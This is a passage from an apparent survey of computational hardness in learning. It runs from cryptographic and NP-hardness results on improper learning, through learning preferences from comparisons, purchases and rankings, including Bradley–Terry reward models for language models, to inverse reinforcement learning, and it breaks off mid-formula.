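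So far the argument covers only rules complex enough to compute y^d, which seems to require a long chain of squarings. Kearns and Valiant moved the squarings into the description of the option. In the small example, we can describe the ciphertext 13 by the list y, y², y⁴, y⁸, y¹⁶ mod 55, which is 13, 4, 16, 36, 31. Because 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, decryption now only has to multiply 13, 4, 36 and 31 mod 55. The secret is which numbers to multiply. Learning is no easier than before, since Eve could have computed the list herself. Feature expansion made rules with a few lists easy to learn, but here it only makes the rule simpler.

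Boolean formulas of polynomial size can compute this multiplication, so if the cipher is secure, they are hard to learn whatever form the learner's output takes. Kearns and Valiant proved the same, under similar assumptions, for finite automata (machines with a fixed set of states that read an input one symbol at a time) and for circuits with a constant number of layers of majority gates.

Later researchers used other ciphers to reach rules that look more like human preferences. Suppose Dana accepts a flat only if it passes several points systems, perhaps for comfort, cost and location. Klivans and Sherstov showed that such rules are hard to learn when the number of points systems grows as any fixed power of n, assuming that a problem about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard. Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson proposed ciphers whose decryption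 rules depend on only about log n of the n features. With 1,000 features that is about ten, but there are 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten features from 1,000. If their ciphers are secure, a rule can be hard to learn even when it depends on very few of a flat's features.

Angluin and Kharitonov extended several of these results to learners that may ask about options they invent. They used ciphers that stay secure when the attacker can choose ciphertexts and have them decrypted.

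Nobody has proved any of these ciphers secure, and people trust them because attempts to break them have failed. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Anthropic's new quantum algorithms for module lattices, a structured kind of lattice, do not break lattice-based cryptography.

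### Labels that nothing could fit

In *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz give a way to show that learning is hard without using a cipher. To cover improper learners too, they compare samples that some rule in the class fits with samples whose labels are so random that no efficient learner could fit them.

Suppose a coin toss decides the label of each of m flats. Any fixed hypothesis has at most a 2^(−m/8) chance of getting at least three-quarters of the labels right. The learner may choose its hypothesis after seeing some of the labels, but the examples it reads and its own coin tosses determine its output. If these amount to q bits, it has at most 2^q possible outputs, whatever their form, so the chance that any of them gets at least three-quarters of the labels right is at most 2^(q − m/8). With 10,000 bits and 88,000 flats,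 this bound is 2^(−1,000).

An efficient learner could be used to test whether a sample's labels fit some rule in the class or are random. The test runs the learner on examples drawn from the sample, then checks its hypothesis against the whole sample. The hypothesis will probably do well if a rule in the class fits the labels, and will almost certainly do badly if the labels are random. So if no efficient test of this kind exists, neither does an efficient learner. *On Learning vs. Refutation* proves a converse, so learning a class is hard exactly when a task of this kind is hard.

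The method also needs a problem for which telling the two cases apart is plausibly hard. The paper uses random constraint satisfaction problems, such as random 3-SAT, in which an algorithm has to tell formulas that can be satisfied from formulas made of randomly chosen constraints. Feige's conjecture covers random 3-SAT formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n. But the sample must be large enough to defeat a learner with any polynomial running time, so the method needs hardness with n^d constraints for every d. The paper therefore introduces the strong random CSP assumption, which covers many kinds of constraint and any polynomial number of them. Under this assumption, rules made of lists are hard to learn in any form if the number of lists grows with n, however slowly, whereas clause deletion works for any constant number of lists.

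This assumption turned out to be false. Servedio reports that Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer soon found an efficient algorithm for the problem that was assumed to be hard. The general method is still valid because it works with any suitable assumption.

In *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) replaced it with an assumption about K-SAT alone, where each clause joins K literals. They assumed that random K-SAT formulas with n^f(K) clauses are hard to recognise as unsatisfiable, for some f that grows without limit as K does. The best algorithms they knew of needed about n^(K/2) clauses. They also cited proofs that large families of algorithms fail with fewer clauses.

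Their assumption implies that rules are hard to learn when the number of lists grows faster than log n. Daniely and Vardi later restored hardness for any number of lists that grows with n, however slowly, under a slightly different assumption. This hardness means that, for any constant c, no efficient learner can reliably get its error below 1/2 − 1/n^c, which is barely better than guessing.

The same assumption makes it hard to learn even a single list in the agnostic case, where the list fits only some of Dana's answers. Suppose her true rule has k lists and she approves half of the flats. At least one list accepts at least 1/k of the flats she approves and none that she rejects, so it predicts her answer correctly with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(2k). An agnostic learner for single lists would do about as well. Boosting, which runs a learner repeatedly and gives more weight to the flats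 it got wrong, would then combine the results into an accurate predictor. We could therefore learn rules with many lists, which the assumption rules out.

Ghoshal and Saket's theorem about noisy data applied only to learners that output a constant number of points systems. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's result covers every kind of output but needs a stronger assumption. Servedio describes a 2016 theorem of Daniely's that also covers every kind of output, this time for learning points systems. It assumes that random XOR formulas are hard to refute. Each constraint in such a formula requires the number of true variables in a group to be odd or requires it to be even. Under this assumption, even when some points system fits 99% of the data, no efficient learner can be relied on to do noticeably better than chance.

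But these are worst-case results, which allow the errors to fall wherever they do the most harm. Servedio reports efficient algorithms for both single lists and points systems when each label flips independently with a fixed probability below one half. So Dana's occasional misclicks are much less of a problem than a systematic influence that the program's features leave out.

### Why NP-hardness proofs fall short

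Random K-SAT assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP, and theorists would prefer to rely on P ≠ NP alone. *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, 2008) showed that many standard kinds of proof cannot base the hardness of learning on P ≠ NP alone unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes built on top of NP, each containing the one before. It collapses if the classes stop growing at some level, and most specialists expect that they don't.

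The barrier covers proofs that translate each instance of an NP-hard problem into a single learning problem, as the colouring proof does. It also covers some proofs that involve many questions to the learner, provided no question depends on the answer to another.

A later result helps explain why it is difficult to prove that improper learning is NP-hard. In 2021 Hirahara and Nanashima proved that if problems in NP are easy on average, then improper learning is feasible for any distribution of examples that a small circuit can generate. Hirahara (2022) notes in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that if learning under such distributions were NP-hard, then easiness on average would make every problem in NP easy in the worst case too. Proving that such learning is NP-hard would therefore settle whether worst-case hardness in NP implies average-case hardness, a long-standing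 open question.

None of this suggests that improper learning is easy. Goldberg and Kabanets point out in *Witness Encryption and NP-Hardness of Learning* (2025) that one form of the barrier assumes a single reduction that works against hypotheses of every polynomial size. A proof that used a different reduction for each exponent in the size bound would avoid that form of the barrier.

### Finding a short program

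Hirahara's own theorem concerns size-limited learning. The learner answers with a program, which is the most compact form available, because no other way of writing down a rule is shorter than the shortest program by more than a constant. The input is a size limit s and a distribution of labelled options (x, b), given as a circuit that generates them, where x has n bits and b is the label. Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard, under randomised reductions, to tell these two cases apart:

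- Yes: some polynomial-time program of size s gives the right label with probability 1, and it computes a linear function over GF(2).
- No: every program of size s·n^ε gives the right label with probability at most 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−δ)).

Here δ can be any positive constant, and ε is 1/(log log n)^O(1), which shrinks slowly as n grows. A linear function over GF(2) outputs whether an option has an odd or even number of the features in a chosen set. The No case includes programs with unlimited running time.

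The gap between s and s·n^ε can be modest even when n is large. The theorem does not specify the constant in ε, but if it were 1 and n were 65,536, n^ε would be 16 (taking logarithms to base 2). The problem would then be NP-hard even for a learner allowed a program 16 times as long as the shortest one, but the theorem would not cover a learner allowed a program 1,000 times as long.

The proof starts from the problem of satisfying a formula without negations, such as "(A and B) or C", with as few true variables as possible. Even roughly approximating the minimum is NP-hard. The reduction gives each variable a long random string and hides the label of each option in encrypted pieces. A program can reconstruct the label if it contains the strings for A and B, or the string for C. Otherwise it can only guess. Random strings cannot be compressed, so a program's length limits how many it can contain.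 The length of the shortest successful program is therefore a rough measure of how few variables need to be true.

But Hirahara remarks that finding one consistent hypothesis on these instances is easy. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, does it in polynomial time. The hypothesis it finds may be long, because specifying which of n features a rule counts takes about n bits. Deciding whether a short program would also work is NP-hard, and therefore so is finding one. An improper learner can output the long hypothesis instead.

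If Dana's choices were like this, a program could easily predict them, but it could not feasibly find a short statement of what she wants, even in the most flexible language available. Pitt and Valiant's theorem about three lists left open the possibility that a better notation would help, but Hirahara's theorem rules that out for answers this short.

Goldberg and Kabanets extended this result from programs to ordinary circuits. They proved that agnostic learning is NP-hard for circuits up to a certain polynomial size, if the output may exceed that size by at most a factor of the same kind, n^(1/(log log n)^O(1)).

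Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, strengthen the hardness result almost as far as the method allows. They measure the size gap against a number ℓ, which is roughly how many bits of outside advice a procedure needs to generate the examples. Estimating the length of the shortest program that fits most of the examples is NP-hard to within a factor of ℓ^(1−o(1)), just below ℓ. One-way functions exist if and only if this estimation is hard on average to within a large enough constant times ℓ. They also give evidence that their method cannot close the seemingly small gap between these two factors.

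### Getting round the barrier

Blanc and colleagues limited the number of examples and so obtained the first NP-hardness results for improperly learning rules that small circuits can compute. They used the puzzle rules described earlier. Each puzzle is a logical formula whose solution is encoded with an error-correcting code, so anyone who knows most of the encoded bits can recover the whole solution.

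Suppose a fast learner needed only log₂ n examples. These would reveal at most log₂ n bits of the encoded solution. To solve a formula, we could try all n possible values of those bits, run the learner on each, and decode every resulting hypothesis into a candidate solution. Candidates are quick to check, so this would be a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem. With n examples, the same method would require 2ⁿ guesses. The barrier does not apply because this reduction works only against learners that use few examples.

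They also derived a sharper version, in which learning takes exponential time even with some fixed fraction of n examples. That version assumed the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which is false if the ordinary exponential time hypothesis is false, so it lost its support in October 2026. The version that relies on RP ≠ NP is unaffected.

Goldberg and Kabanets instead changed the kind of machine. They proved that improper learning is NP-hard for RAM programs, which can jump directly to any location in memory, and for circuits that can look up bits of a given random string. Both results hold even when the learner's output may be polynomially larger than the true rule. Nobody has proved the same for ordinary circuits without a further assumption.

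If witness encryption exists, improper learning, where the learner may output any efficient hypothesis, can be shown to be NP-hard. This kind of encryption locks a message with a puzzle instead of a key. Anyone who has a solution can read the message, and if the puzzle has no solution, nobody can. Suppose the options are encrypted bits and each label is the bit that was encrypted. If the puzzle has a solution, a small circuit with the solution built in predicts every label. If it has none, no polynomial-size circuit does noticeably better than chance. A learning algorithm that could tell these cases apart could therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution. This resembles Kearns and Valiant's argument, but any NP problem can replace the secret key. Goldberg and Kabanets proved that witness encryption for NP is equivalent to a particular kind of NP-hardness proof for improper learning.

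One objection is that the options in this construction are ciphertexts, and most possible options never occur. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, June 2026) answers part of this objection. It shows that improper learning remains NP-hard when every possible option has some chance of appearing, even if the output is allowed to be almost exponentially larger than the true rule.

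The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that any circuit can be securely scrambled so that it still works but reveals nothing about which of several equivalent circuits it came from. Cryptographers call this indistinguishability obfuscation, and it implies witness encryption. The second is that no system of logical proof is optimal, meaning that for every system, some other system has far shorter proofs of certain logical truths. Both assumptions are plausible but go well beyond P ≠ NP. The proof is also non-constructive, because it shows that a suitable reduction exists but not how to write it down. Although every option can occur, some may be so rare that no learner would ever see them.

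## Learning preferences: a utility function, a ranking or a predictor of choices

So far Dana has judged flats one at a time. Preference data more often consists of comparisons, where a person picks one option over another, or purchases, where she picks the best bundle she can afford. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have devised special forms for the preferences behind these choices. Some of these forms are easier to learn when the learner may output a less restricted kind of hypothesis. Others are hard to learn because the choices are noisy or the data is scarce.

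### Deciding by the most important difference

Suppose Dana ranks the features by importance. To choose between two flats, she checks the most important feature and takes the flat that has it. If both flats have it or neither does, she moves on to the next feature. This is a lexicographic preference, named after the way dictionaries order words. Psychologists have proposed a rule of this kind, "take-the-best", as a model of how people make quick judgements, such as which of two German cities is larger.

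To learn such a preference, a program has to find the order of the features. If some order fits all of Dana's comparisons, a greedy algorithm can find one. It picks any feature that never favours the flat she turned down, puts it next in the order, discards the comparisons it decides, and repeats with the comparisons that remain. The algorithm always has a feature to pick, because the most important unused feature in a correct order always qualifies.

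The greedy algorithm is much less reliable when no order fits all the data. Schmitt and Martignon (2006) proved in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* that finding the order with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a number of mistakes within a constant factor of the minimum. The greedy algorithm's mistakes can exceed the minimum by a factor proportional to the number of features. It follows that, unless RP = NP, no efficient learner that must output an order succeeds in the agnostic case. The VC dimension is only the number of features, so the difficulty doesn't come from a lack of data.

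A points system is the obvious looser output. With three features, weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce a lexicographic order, because each weight exceeds the sum of those after it. But this works only when each feature has a limited number of values. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, cite a result known since 1954 that no utility function can represent lexicographic preferences over two or more real-valued attributes. If Dana always took the lower rent, however small the difference, and used floor area only to break ties, a preference predictor could describe her choices exactly, but no utility function could.

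Allowing looser forms of output does not, in general, make it easy to learn from noisy choices. Suppose Dana only ever compares a flat whose only feature is a lift with a flat that has other features but no lift. She takes the second flat exactly when it has at least one feature that she ranks above a lift. Her rule is then an "or" of features, and swapping yes and no turns it into a single list of requirements. A learner that could handle arbitrary noise in lexicographic choices could therefore also handle it in single lists. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's assumption about random K-SAT rules that out, whatever form the output takes.

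### Preferences that depend on other features

Dana may prefer a garden to a balcony on the ground floor, but a balcony to a garden higher up. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, can express this. For each feature, it has a table that gives the preferred value, which may depend on the values of certain other features, called the feature's parents. Each entry applies *ceteris paribus*, meaning to two flats that differ only in that feature. Such a pair is called a swap. A CP-net ranks two flats that differ in several features only if a chain of swaps leads from one to the other, with each step an improvement, so it leaves many pairs undecided.

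*Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* (Dimopoulos et al., 2009) proves that learning CP-nets from pairwise comparisons is intractable, even under several simplifying assumptions. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) reports that the problem remains hard even when no feature has more than two parents and the two options in each comparison differ in at most two features.

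The problem becomes easy if every comparison is a swap, the number of parents is limited, and no feature depends on itself through a chain of parents. Each swap gives one entry in one table, and the learner can build the network feature by feature, choosing parents from the features it has already placed. With twenty features and at most two parents each, it tries at most 191 sets of parents for each feature. The learner still outputs a CP-net, so the problem is easier because the data is more informative.

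If a feature can have any number of parents, the obstacle becomes the amount of data needed. Alanazi and colleagues calculated that the VC dimension for swaps is then 2ⁿ − 1, which is about a million for twenty features. The number of examples a learner needs is roughly proportional to the VC dimension, whatever form its output takes. With at most two parents per feature, their lower bound on the VC dimension is 75.

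In the simplest CP-nets, no feature has parents, so Dana prefers one value of each feature regardless of the rest. *The Complexity of Learning Separable Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (Lang and Mengin, 2009) showed that how hard these CP-nets are to learn depends on what "fitting the data" means.

Suppose Dana picks a quiet, unfurnished flat without a balcony over a noisy, furnished flat with one. We can infer only that she prefers quiet, or unfurnished, or no balcony. Each comparison gives a clause like this, so finding tastes compatible with every comparison is the satisfiability problem. Lang and Mengin proved that deciding whether such tastes exist is NP-complete, and remains so if a single overall ranking must respect both the tastes and all the comparisons.

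The problem becomes easy if the tastes alone must imply every comparison. Dana would then have to prefer quiet, unfurnished and no balcony, and the algorithm would only have to check that no two comparisons require opposite tastes. But this condition is usually too strict, because it rules out giving up one thing she likes for another. If she likes both quiet and balconies, no CP-net of this kind implies that she would take a quiet flat without a balcony over a noisy flat with one.

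An improper learner can avoid the satisfiability problem by leaving Dana's taste for each feature open, keeping both "prefers quiet" and "prefers noisy" as possibilities until evidence rules one out. Its output fits her comparisons, but if she only reports which flat she chose, nothing is ever ruled out, so in every comparison the output allows either flat to win.

A points system makes more useful predictions. If any weights fit the comparisons, linear programming finds some, and the sign of each weight shows whether Dana likes or dislikes that feature. But sometimes no weights fit, even though the comparisons are compatible with fixed tastes. For example, Dana might prefer a flat with only a balcony to one with only a lift, but prefer a flat with a lift and a garden to one with a balcony and a garden. She can like all three features and still choose this way, but no weights fit these choices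 because adding a garden to both flats gives each the same number of extra points.

### Predicting what someone will buy

Economists usually infer preferences from purchases. Suppose Dana faces a list of prices p and has a budget B each week. She buys the bundle x that maximises her utility U(x) among those she can afford (p·x ≤ B). The revealed-preference problem is to work out U from her past purchases, or at least to predict what she will buy next.

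Sydney Afriat showed in the 1960s that if any utility function explains a finite set of purchases, then so does one that is concave (extra amounts add less and less value) and made of linear pieces, and he gave an algorithm for constructing it. But a function can explain past purchases without predicting future ones, as Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) point out in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*. They report a theorem of Beigman and Vohra that if we assume only that Dana likes more of everything, no finite number of purchases allows any useful guarantee about her next one, even with unlimited computing time. Beigman and Vohra also showed that a finite number is enough under a condition that limits jumps in her purchases.

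Computational limits can also prevent a utility function that explains past purchases from predicting new ones. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman proved that if any utility function explains a set of purchases, one that is easy to maximise also explains them. Zadimoghaddam and Roth observe that such a function cannot predict the choices of a buyer whose real utility function is intractable to maximise. If it did, maximising it would be a fast way to solve the intractable problem.

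Efficient learning becomes possible with stronger assumptions about the buyer. Zadimoghaddam and Roth first assume that utility is linear, meaning each good has a fixed value per unit, and that the shop has a limited stock of each good. Dana then buys whatever gives the most value per pound until it runs out, and moves on to the next best. If coffee costs £4 and tea £2, and she buys all the coffee before any tea, a unit of coffee must be worth at least twice as much to her as a unit of tea. If she buys tea first when coffee rises to £6, a unit of coffee is worth at most three times as much.

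Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit of this kind for every pair of goods. It can then predict which she will buy first unless the ratio of their prices falls between the limits. More purchases narrow the gap until price ratios rarely fall inside it, so the learner never has to find out whether coffee is worth 2.3 or 2.7 times as much as tea. The paper extends the method to utilities that add up a separate concave function for each good, with a limit on how sharply each function may bend.

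Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced the number of purchases needed to learn linear utilities from about d²/ε to about d/ε, where d is the number of goods and ε is the error. For 20 goods and an error of 5%, the number falls from 8,000 to 400, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their algorithm is also efficient. They extend the bound to buyers who only mostly follow a linear utility function, but without guaranteeing a fast algorithm.

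In both papers the learner outputs a utility function but is judged only on the bundles that function predicts. Both count a predicted bundle as correct if Dana would value it as much as the one she chose. A learner can therefore get the value of coffee wrong and still succeed, provided the mistake rarely changes the predicted bundle. The guarantees cover only predictions of what Dana will buy, even though the output looks like a description of her values.

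Recovering the utility function itself requires more informative data. Balcan and colleagues also study a learner that can set the prices and the budget. It can raise the price of coffee until Dana switches to tea, which narrows down their relative value to her. If n bits are enough to write down each value, the learner can identify a linear utility function exactly, apart from its scale, from a number of purchases proportional to nd.

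The difficulty of learning preferences also depends on the kind of utility function. If Dana only wants coffee and milk in a fixed proportion, a constant number of purchases is enough to learn this preference, because each purchase shows the proportion. Balcan and colleagues found that when the same kind of function is learned from stated values of random bundles, the number of examples needed grows with d/ε. For these preferences, purchases are more informative than stated values.

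Many valuations are neither linear nor fixed in their proportions. A valuation is submodular if each item adds less value when the person already has more. A second balcony, for example, is worth less to Dana than the first. In 2011, Maria-Florina Balcan and Nicholas Harvey studied submodular valuations that never fall as items are added. They proved that a learner shown random bundles of n items and their values can estimate the value of most bundles to within a factor of about √n. The learner outputs the square root of a points system. They also proved that no learner with polynomially many examples can guarantee a factor much better than n^(1/3), whatever form its output takes. For 1,000 items, ignoring logarithms, these factors are about 32 and 10. The lower bound holds because the examples contain too little information, so a faster computer would not help.

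### From a predictor to a ranking

*Learning to Order Things* (Cohen, Schapire and Singer, 2011; first published in 1999) divides the problem of ranking into two stages. The first stage, which is easy, is to learn a preference predictor PREF(u, v) that outputs a number between 0 and 1, with a high number meaning that u should come before v. The second stage is to find the ranking that agrees best with this predictor, which is NP-hard.

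For the first stage, suppose the program has several criteria that each rank the flats, such as rent, commuting time and size. PREF is a weighted average of their verdicts. After each round of Dana's choices, an algorithm called Hedge reduces the weight of each criterion according to how often it disagreed with her. Her choices don't have to be consistent, and may even contain cycles. If L is the total loss of the best single criterion, measured as its rate of disagreement with Dana summed over all rounds, and there are N criteria, the total loss of PREF is at most

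(L ln(1/β) + ln N)/(1 − β),

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly the weights change. With 20 criteria and β = 0.9, if the best criterion disagrees with 10% of her choices over 1,000 rounds, PREF disagrees with at most about 13.5%.

The second stage is harder because PREF can contain cycles. Suppose there are three flats and three equally weighted criteria:

- Rent ranks them A, B, C.
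- Commuting time ranks them B, C, A.
- Size ranks them C, A, B.

A ranks above B on two of the three criteria, B ranks above C on two, and C ranks above A on two. So PREF is 2/3 for each of these comparisons and 1/3 for each reverse comparison.

The agreement between a ranking and PREF is the sum of PREF(u, v) over all pairs in which the ranking puts u above v. The ranking A, B, C scores 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 5/3. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B also score 5/3, and the other three score 4/3. No ranking can score 2, because that would require agreeing with the majority on all three pairs, and the majority preferences form a cycle.

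With only three flats, the program can check all six rankings. With many flats the cycles overlap, and the way we break one cycle limits how we can break others. The hardness proof starts from cyclic ordering, an NP-complete problem. Given a collection of triples (a, b, c), the task is to decide whether some ranking puts every triple in the order a, b, c or one of its rotations. Cohen and colleagues turn each triple into a cycle like the one above. A ranking then achieves the best conceivable agreement exactly when it solves the cyclic ordering problem.

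The problem is hard even if each criterion sorts the flats into only three levels. If there are only two levels, so that every criterion is a yes/no feature, the program can solve it in linear time by adding up the weights of the features each flat has and sorting by the total. The resulting ranking agrees with PREF as well as any ranking can.

For the general case, Cohen and colleagues give a greedy algorithm. For each flat, it adds up the strengths PREF gives for ranking that flat above each of the others, and subtracts the strengths PREF gives for ranking each of the others above it. It puts the flat with the highest total first, removes it, and repeats with the rest. The resulting ranking achieves at least half of the best possible agreement. This is a weak guarantee, since the better of a random ranking and its reverse also achieves at least half. In practice the algorithm did much better.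 On random preference functions small enough for the researchers to find the best ranking, an improved version came within about 5% of it.

A program can skip the second stage if it only has to predict Dana's choices and doesn't have to present the flats in a list. Turning an accurate predictor into a list may both take extra computing time and reduce accuracy.

### One score for each answer

Developers of language models often collect people's choices between two answers to the same prompt and train a reward model on them. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer one score r and predicts that a person will choose A over B with probability

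1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If each score is a weighted sum of features, finding the weights that best fit the choices is a convex problem, which an algorithm can solve efficiently. This guarantee doesn't hold when a neural network computes the scores. Restricting the model to one score per answer limits which choices it can predict, but doesn't cause the difficulty of training neural networks.

Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 2/3. The model can match these probabilities only if the score differences r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A each equal ln 2, but the three differences always add up to zero. The model's best fit gives all three answers the same score, which predicts a probability of 1/2 for either choice in every pair.

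A single score can give the wrong order even without a cycle. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time. A beats both B and C. But if each pair appears equally often in the data, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total wins, and B has more wins than A because it beats C so often. The model predicts that people will choose B over A about 54% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time.

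A general preference model instead takes both answers as input and outputs the probability that a person will choose the first. It can represent both examples exactly. The simplest version has to run once for every pair, or 4,950 times for 100 answers. In 2024, Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed a version that needs less computation. It gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score, so 100 answers require only 100 lists. If each list has two numbers, we can picture it as an arrow on a page. The model compares two answers using the lengths of their arrows and the angle from one to the other. Three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, produce a cycle, and making them longer strengthens all three preferences.

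A program using such a model still has to choose an answer, and in a cycle there is always another answer that people would prefer. *Learning to Order Things* showed that finding the ranking that best agrees with a preference predictor is NP-hard. But for any given set of answers, there is always a lottery such that people would choose no answer in the set over a random draw more than half the time, and the program can find it efficiently with linear programming. In the cycle above, the lottery gives each answer a probability of one third. This is another convex relaxation, since the program outputs probabilities instead of a single winner.

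### How the options are described

The way a program represents the options can make preferences hard to learn, whatever form the output takes. Suppose a letting website encrypted each flat's description with a secret key before passing it to the learner. This would lose no information, but if the cipher were secure and descriptions rarely repeated, even a rule as simple as "accept quiet flats" would become infeasible to learn.

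*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested a less extreme version of this. It kept the learning method and the form of output fixed and changed only the learner's information about which options are similar.

The options were 50 short descriptions of morally relevant actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten aspects of value, including morality, fairness, honesty and loyalty. Other people judged how similar the two actions in a pair were. The researchers then collected similarity judgements from a range of language models, including GPT-4o, and measured how closely each model's judgements matched the human ones.

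Each learner used one model's similarities to predict the ratings. In the first phase it worked with 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps it saw ten of them, chose one, and received the human rating plus a little noise. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 actions without further feedback.

Learners whose similarities were closer to human ones generally chose better-rated actions. For unseen actions, the correlation between human-likeness and average rating was 0.63 for morality. It was positive for nine of the ten aspects, and the lowest of these was enjoyability at 0.23. The researchers suspect difficulty was the exception because how difficult an action seems depends on the person's own abilities.

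Human-like similarities between seen and unseen actions mattered most. For morality, the correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers measured human-likeness on those pairs alone, and fell to 0.50 when they used only pairs of seen actions. This matched their theoretical analysis. A learner needs the similarities between seen and unseen actions to decide which of its past ratings are relevant to a new action.

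A control experiment compared human similarity judgements with similarities based only on the length of each description. The learner had to predict either morality or length. The table shows results from the first phase, where actions scoring below 50 count as bad.

| Source of similarities | What the learner had to predict | Average score | Bad actions in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | Morality | 80.0 | 38 |
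| Description length | Morality | 44.1 | 594 |
| Human judgements | Description length | 70.2 | 72 |
| Description length | Description length | 80.4 | 31 |

So human-like similarities help when items that people consider similar also have similar target values, as was the case for most of these ratings, but they are not better for every task.

The experiment is small, and its ratings come from English-speaking internet users in the United States. The effect was also much weaker when Wynn and colleagues had nine language models choose the actions directly. Most of the models averaged less than one immoral action during the whole learning phase, and the correlation between human-likeness and average rating was only 0.1. The researchers attribute the weaker effect to the models' extensive prior training on human preferences, which left little room for improvement on such a simple task.

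## Inferring rewards: one reward, a set of rewards or a policy

Much of what people do makes sense only as part of a plan. If Dana takes a cheap, noisy flat for six months, she may be saving for a quiet one. A program that treats her choice as a simple comparison between flats will infer that she likes noise. To learn from planned behaviour, researchers usually assume that the person is maximising a reward over time, and try to infer that reward from the person's actions.

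### The problem and its trivial answer

The standard model of acting over time is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions
- transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to each other state
- a reward function R
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards from any state. Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy when the rewards are given. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of an expert, who is assumed to act optimally, and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal.

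Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards qualify in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a list with one number per state, and number the actions so that the expert always takes action 1. Write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under action 1 and Pₐ for the table under another action a. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every a,

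(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state under the expert's policy. So the condition requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the expert's action as under any other action. These constraints are linear in R.

Suppose there are only two flats, one noisy and one quiet. Each month Dana decides where to live next month, and she always decides on the quiet flat. Under this policy, the quiet flat has the value R_Q/(1 − γ) and the noisy flat has the value R_N + γR_Q/(1 − γ). The constraint is that the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

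R_Q ≥ R_N.

A reward of 1 for each month in the quiet flat and 0 in the noisy one satisfies this. So do rewards of −4 and −5, respectively. So does a reward of zero for both flats, because every policy in any MDP, including Dana's, is optimal under zero reward. Watching her for longer would not exclude the zero reward, because the calculation already assumes we know her whole policy.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the reward as only partially identifiable, because several rewards usually fit the same policy. It adds that the learner needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, and that any simple model will be partly wrong. The rest of this section assumes that the expert acts optimally or nearly so.

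### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Several changes to a reward function leave an optimal policy optimal:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- adding the same constant to every reward, if the process never ends
- adding γψ(s′) − ψ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where ψ is any function of the state
- lowering the reward for actions that the policy never takes.

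The third change is potential-based shaping, which the lecture notes *Inverse RL* trace to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, combines it with rescaling in one formula, αR + γψ(s′) − ψ(s), where α must be positive. Shaping has no effect on behaviour because the extra terms cancel. On a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they add up to

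−ψ(s₀) + γψ(s₁) − γψ(s₁) + γ²ψ(s₂) − … = −ψ(s₀),

which depends only on where Dana starts.

The shaped reward makes the same policy optimal, but it may look nothing like the original. For example, if Dana's original reward is 1 for each month in the quiet flat, γ = 0.9, and ψ is 10 for the quiet flat and 0 for the noisy one, then after shaping she gets 9 for moving into the quiet flat, −9 for moving out, and 0 for staying in either. Someone reading the shaped reward would think that she enjoys moving in and gets nothing from living there.

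The difference can matter when the world changes. Suppose the program stores these numbers as scores for Dana's decisions, so that deciding to move into the quiet flat scores 9. In another city, the landlord of the quiet flat turns down half of all applications. Dana should stay in the quiet flat once she has it, according to the original reward. But under the stored scores, an application earns 9 even if it fails, so the best plan is to keep moving out and reapplying.

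Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an exact description of every reward that fits a given policy. Their tasks last a fixed number of steps H, without discounting, and the reward may depend on the state, the action and the step. A reward fits exactly when it has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − c(s, a),

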